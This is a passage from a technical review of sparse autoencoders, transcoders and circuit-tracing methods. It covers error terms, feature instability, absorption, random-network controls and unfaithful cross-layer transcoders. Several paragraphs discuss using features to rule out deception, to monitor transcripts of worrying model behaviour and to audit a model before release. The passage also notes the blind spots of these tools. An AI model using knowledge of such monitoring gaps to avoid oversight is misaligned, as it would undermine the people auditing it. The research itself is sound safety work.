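An error term can be small and still affect the model's output. An earlier version of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that error terms made up only 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. The autoencoder's training favours large variations, but a small one may carry the information that determines which verb the model predicts.

A 2025 project on Gemma 2 2B, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, investigated what SAE error terms do, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Its results are preliminary. The researchers first found that their average faithfulness score was misleading, because they had calculated faithfulness separately for each sentence, which gives extreme values when the model has almost no preference to explain. If nine sentences score 0 and one scores 10, the average is 1, a perfect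 score. When they kept only sentences on which the model was confident, the faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

The formula in *Sparse Feature Circuits* takes averages before dividing, so it avoids the extreme values. It could still hide a split between sentences the circuit explains and sentences it doesn't.

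The project then replaced the residual-stream error terms at the last word before the verb with their averages, in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. It rose to 0.75–0.85 when the researchers restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values while keeping the error terms at their averages. The error terms therefore seem to matter largely because they help produce those later features. This makes it harder to trace a computation backward, since a researcher might reach an interpretable feature for a plural subject and then find that its causes lie mostly in error terms.

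The researchers suggest that the error terms hold intermediate steps of a feature that the model builds up over several layers. The error terms may instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders failed to learn, or removing them may simply give later layers such unusual input that they stop working. The last explanation is probably incomplete. Copying error terms from a sentence with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the error terms must carry some information about the subject.

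It is unclear how much of the error larger dictionaries would remove. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that reconstruction error falls with dictionary size according to a power law plus a constant:

error = c + a n⁻ᵇ

where n is the number of features and a, b and c are fitted values. Suppose c is 0.10, a small dictionary has an error of 0.30, and each tenfold increase in size halves the part above c. The error then falls to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125, but never below 0.10.

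The paper also splits the error into a linear part, which a linear function of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part is large and may contain features that a bigger dictionary would learn. The nonlinear part is harder for new autoencoders to learn, so it probably contains fewer such features, but it still affects the model's predictions in proportion to its size. The constant comes from fits to autoencoders from 2024, though, and better training methods could lower it. The paper reports some ways to reduce the nonlinear error.

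### Running the model on written explanations

All these tests use the features' exact numerical activations, even when nobody understands what the features mean. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test that replaces the activations with predictions made from written explanations of the features. They estimated that making these predictions for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500–25,000.

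Paulo and Belrose carried out a cheaper version at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Their transcoder for one MLP in Pythia-160M had 32,768 features, of which 32 fired on each token. The test had four steps:

1. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature from its activating examples.
2. Llama 3 8B read the explanation and a passage, and predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature would fire on the last token.
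3. The researchers rescaled each feature's predictions to match the distribution of its real activations, and kept the 32 strongest.
4. They put the result through the transcoder's ordinary decoder and ran the rest of the model.

The transcoder test used 10,000 passages and required 327 million predictions. When the researchers simulated every feature, the model performed about as badly as when they set the MLP's output to zero. Its loss matched that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data. Without the rescaling, the model performed like one that had barely been trained. An autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

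The main problem was false alarms. Only about one feature in a thousand fires on a given token. Even if the predictions were right for 99% of inactive features, they would wrongly mark about 327 as active, ten times the number that actually fire. In practice, they were right for about 80%, which would produce more than 6,500 false alarms. The rescaling suppressed most of these but also many correct predictions.

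The explanations and the model reading them are as responsible for the failure as the features are. One sentence cannot capture everything in an encoder vector, and a stronger model might make better predictions. Paulo and Belrose did better than zeroing the MLP when they rescaled the predictions using their empirical distribution, and they expect more calibration data to help. Still, a label that helps a person recognise a feature's examples can be far too vague to predict when the feature is inactive.

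### Explaining a single prediction in GPT-2 small

Another strict test is whether the links between features explain why a model predicted a particular next token. Researchers replicated the method of Marks and colleagues in GPT-2 small and tried this test on five short prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". They looked for the most influential feature just before the output, then for the features that drove it.

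The final feature clearly matched the model's top prediction in only two of the five cases, promoting closing brackets in one and "question" in the other. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that follow Michael, which narrows down the answer but doesn't explain why the model predicted "Jordan". Even in the two cases that matched, the features further back in the graph had no clear meaning or seemed to concern casual exclamations. The researchers concluded that the graphs did not explain the predictions, although ablating some individual features had sensible effects.

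Five prompts, with one final feature each, are a small sample, and a prediction may depend on many features together. The researchers attributed the shortfall to using autoencoders that each describe a single place in the model, and cited Anthropic's addition graphs as evidence that cross-layer transcoders do better. Those graphs come from a different model and a task with unusually clear steps, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the transcoders.

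### What researchers expect from features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues saw the "ambitious dream" of listing every feature and ruling out deception as a reason to accept the expense of very large dictionaries. They thought that much of the remaining work might be a difficult problem of engineering and scale, which leading AI companies are good at solving. For one MLP with 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. It might need a large share of the model's training text to learn rare features, and training it could cost more than training the model.

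They also warned that even with a perfect dictionary, someone would still have to turn millions of small facts into an understanding of the whole. The programme is attractive because it aims to support claims such as that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Partial coverage cannot support such a claim, so researchers who give up on near-complete coverage also give up, at least for now, on using features to establish it.

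Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards more modest goals in 2025. In March, it reported that autoencoder features did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it deprioritized autoencoder research. In December, the team, led by Nanda, set out a "pragmatic" approach of starting from concrete safety problems, measuring progress on tasks with checkable results and preferring simple methods where they worked, rather than trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

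The argument for testing a method on a practical task is that the test can expose failures that a high percentage of recovered loss does not reveal. Its weakness is that researchers have to know what to test for, whereas unsupervised dictionaries can turn up features nobody was looking for, such as the one for base64 text that encodes readable words.

Anthropic still uses features, mainly to investigate particular behaviours. A dictionary can be useful for this even if it leaves much of the model's computation unexplained. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic calls autoencoders a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviours. Its researchers typically start with transcripts of worrying behaviour, find the features active in them, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs.

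A more immediate problem is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. One experiment averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. On Qwen 2.5 7B, another model judged the resulting features the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they captured less detail, which made them less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from. Accuracy was 74%, compared with 95% for ordinary features, which often capture specific phrases.

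Anthropic has also developed a tool that produces text directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that autoencoders and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The rebuilt vectors explain 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

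Auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched languages. The descriptions suggested a cause, which the auditors confirmed by finding faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

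These descriptions seem to succeed where the explanations in Paulo and Belrose's test failed, but the tasks are very different. A natural language autoencoder produces several paragraphs about one activation for a model trained to decode them, whereas a feature's label is a single fixed sentence that has to predict the feature's activity on any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measure how well they rebuild the activation, not whether the model still makes the same predictions when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.

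The descriptions can also be false. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them with other methods, including steering and attribution graphs. They note that autoencoder features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage. Their own method reads one layer at a time and leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, so finding nothing suspicious in the descriptions does not rule out a problem either.

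## Whether the features and circuits belong to the model or to the method

Even a dictionary that rebuilt every activation perfectly might not consist of units that the model uses. Suppose part of the residual stream varies within a plane and can point in any direction in it. One autoencoder could learn three features for it, with decoder vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could learn three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Any point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two neighbouring vectors from either set, so both dictionaries rebuild it exactly with at most two active features. Each feature would fire on its own range of text, and steering with any of the six would change the output, even though nothing in the model makes one set more correct than the other.

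### Autoencoders trained from different starting points

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features for the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features passed. In the plane example, no features would pass, because the closest vectors are 60 degrees apart and so have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

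Larger dictionaries shared a smaller portion of their features across training runs. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the shared portion was 30%. Adding more runs increased the number of matched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared one Pythia autoencoder with eight others, about 35% of its features still had no match in any of them. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, seems to fire on fragments inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that appear in another run.

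How much the features differ between runs depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common between runs, but they used ReLU autoencoders and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more consistent.

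In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a similar decoder vector. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

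The unstable features matter less. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic explanations mention substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, so many of the unstable ones probably respond to spelling rather than meaning.

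The unstable features as a group, however, occupy much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because, as with the plane at the start of this section, many different sets of vectors cover it equally well. The researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in GPT-2.

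Features that do reappear are not necessarily the model's own. All the runs minimise the same loss, so they can share its biases.

### An "S" feature that is silent on "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified one such bias. In an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on words that start with S and identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word and a linear probe can read its first letter from the same activations. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

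Feature 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but the feature fires about five times as strongly. The two features therefore add similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers ablated features on "short" and measured the model's preference for S as the first letter, ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the feature's decoder vector.

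This is feature absorption, and a two-dimensional example can show how the sparsity penalty causes it. If "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), then the word "short" produces (1, 1).

| Dictionary | What fires on "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorption | (1, 1) at strength 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |

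Both dictionaries reconstruct the word perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower sparsity penalty. Absorption requires the general feature to stay off for "short". An encoder vector of (1, −1) does this by giving the feature a score of 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short".

"Short" suppresses "starts with S" only in the autoencoder, but anyone who traced the general feature backwards would mistake the −1 in its encoder vector for a mechanism in the model. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a newer design, still uses their first-letter test to measure absorption.

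### Readable features in random networks

If a feature's readability came from what the model has learned, an untrained model should have few readable features. Bricken and colleagues checked this in a one-layer model with their shuffled-weights control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested it in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix. In others they randomized everything except the trained embeddings, or used the model as it was before training.

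They trained autoencoders on every version and sampled 100 features from each. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text really activated the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models.

The explanations of the random networks' features can be correct. Even with random weights, a token enters the network as the same vector every time, and later layers preserve some of that information. A feature can therefore fire on one word, and an explanation describing this is correct even though the feature reflects nothing the model has learned. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector at every appearance, and the explanations' scores fell to near chance.

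The random networks' features also tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features fired on a wider variety of tokens in deeper layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores can miss this difference. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained model.

Checking whether features reappear across autoencoder training runs is a better test than scoring their explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized GPT-2, many explanations still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The stable features in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the model learned in training.

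### Known features and partly random dictionaries

A dictionary can't be compared with a language model's true features because nobody has a list of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial activations from a known list of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, using the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

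When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design recovered only 3 of 3,200 features despite explaining about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

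The artificial task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because there is less room to tell features apart. About 20 features share 100 dimensions, whereas the researchers' autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B typically had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial features fire independently, and features that fire together cause other problems, such as absorption.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained partly random autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. In the most successful version, each decoder vector started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction.

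| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted version is only partly random, because its encoder could learn freely and the limit of 0.8 still leaves the decoder considerable freedom. A vector made of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts useful direction stays within the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the useful direction, while two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Autoencoders with completely fixed random decoders did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing. They still matched the fully trained version at identifying a concept from one feature, but in a dictionary of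 73,728 features, one can easily match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

### A transcoder that memorizes an input

An autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model, but a transcoder stands in for a computation, so it can give the right output by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

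|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned these two features for each entry. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature that fires on this list and outputs the whole answer, and the ordinary features for the first three entries shifted so that they did not fire on it. Having one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, but the original model processes this list like any other.

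The difference matters on inputs similar to the memorized one. Suppose the memorized feature fires at ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to each of the first three entries. On (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (1.2, 1, 1), if the ordinary features stay inactive, it gives (1.2, 1.2, 1.2), because a change to the first entry also affects the other two.

One possible remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's. In Olah's example, this removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly distorted. Real text repeats many passages, such as software licences, so transcoders for language models have many opportunities to memorise.

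Olah points out that single-layer transcoders can differ from the model's computation only to a limited extent, because they have to match the model's real activations after every MLP.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

That protection is weaker in a cross-layer transcoder, where features from early layers can also supply the outputs of later MLPs. Lange and colleagues argued in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (February 2026) that training rewards these transcoders for skipping intermediate steps.

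They built a two-layer model by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has the neurons ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), and a matching pair for c and d. If a pair's inputs differ, one of its neurons outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Otherwise both output 0. The second MLP adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs of inputs differ.

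A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both MLPs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table for combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Single-layer transcoders trained for comparison found both steps of the computation. If the cross-layer account were correct, cutting the connection from the first MLP to the second would not affect the answer, but in the actual model it destroys the answer.

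The sparsity penalty again favours the wrong account. In the usual version, the penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A single feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4.

A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 possible inputs, but it may be impossible to learn for much of language. The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers.

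The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Using single-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues found features for forms of "sell" working together with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering with them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had simply memorized the licence.

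Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct, since nobody knows how Gemma does this. The steering result does not settle the question, because the model may rely little on the verb features in normal use. Their argument is also relevant to the addition graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which come from a cross-layer transcoder. The interventions on Haiku are evidence that it computes the rough size and last digit of a sum in separate paths, but the number of steps in each path is less certain.

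### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers may not always need learned features to find a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the entries of an MLP's output vector, which mix many neurons together, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves.

On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the neurons' own activity made circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a set of modified gradient rules, closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons then preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The much larger neuron counts in earlier work on the same task are therefore weak evidence that features have an advantage. Neurons also leave no error term, because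 they are part of the original model.

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's case study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to the state capital, Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the six groups Anthropic had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made it name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, for the idea of a state, did not change the top answer.

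The researchers knew which groups to look for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, so selection partly explains the match. Some labels are also imprecise. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un". The steering results are better evidence, especially those for a single "say a capital" neuron. Changing its strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

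### Reproducing Anthropic's feature results

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. They reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 activates on words related to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and activates more strongly the more closely a sentence relates to coffee. The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with moderate steering it wrote about coffee.

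Other features do not match their automatic labels. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", and therefore also on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on exposure in photography.

In the coffin example, the label is more at fault than the feature, because the feature's effect on the output matches the text it fires on. The problems with steering are harder to dismiss. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in middle layers, often produced chaotic text in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The strength needed also varied from feature to feature. They tested only a few examples and do not estimate how common the failures are, but they argue that even a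 few easily found failures are a concern for safety-critical uses.

### Causal tests and competing descriptions

The case studies include causal tests that a nearly random dictionary would probably fail. In the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, a program learns which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan. The program can choose from the whole dictionary, so it can combine many imprecise directions. Researchers replaced Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature with "9 plus 9" without any such fitting, and the model still produced the predicted wrong year, 1998.

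Passing a test like this shows that a feature overlaps with something the model uses, but not that the two are the same. The "short" feature in Gemma strongly affects the model's choice of first letter, yet it combines two pieces of information that the model may well represent separately.

Agreement between models is also some evidence that features belong to the models, but two autoencoders can agree because they were trained on similar text with the same loss. The Dallas result is more convincing because the researchers used different units as well as a different model. It supports the claim that both models identify Texas as an intermediate step, whether or not either has a distinct unit for it.

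Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, which can also be usefully divided in other ways. For example, ten features and a single curve both describe the character counts in Haiku. Olah distinguishes a description that is more complicated than necessary, which mainly creates extra work, from one that gives the wrong mechanism, which undermines the purpose of the research.

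Two accounts of a computation can contradict each other in a way that two dictionaries for the same activations do not. The XOR model computes its answer in two steps, so the one-step account is wrong even though it matches the model's output on every input. A reader of the paper by Lange and colleagues objected that this matters only if the wrong account leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that two systems could multiply every pair of numbers correctly but work differently inside, one using repeated addition and the other the method taught in school.

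Interventions can distinguish between such accounts even when the outputs never differ. For real models, Lange and colleagues recommend the test that exposed the error in the XOR model, which is to cut the connection through which one layer passes a suspected intermediate result to the next. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably reinforcing the same feature, and if it doesn't, the graph is missing a step.
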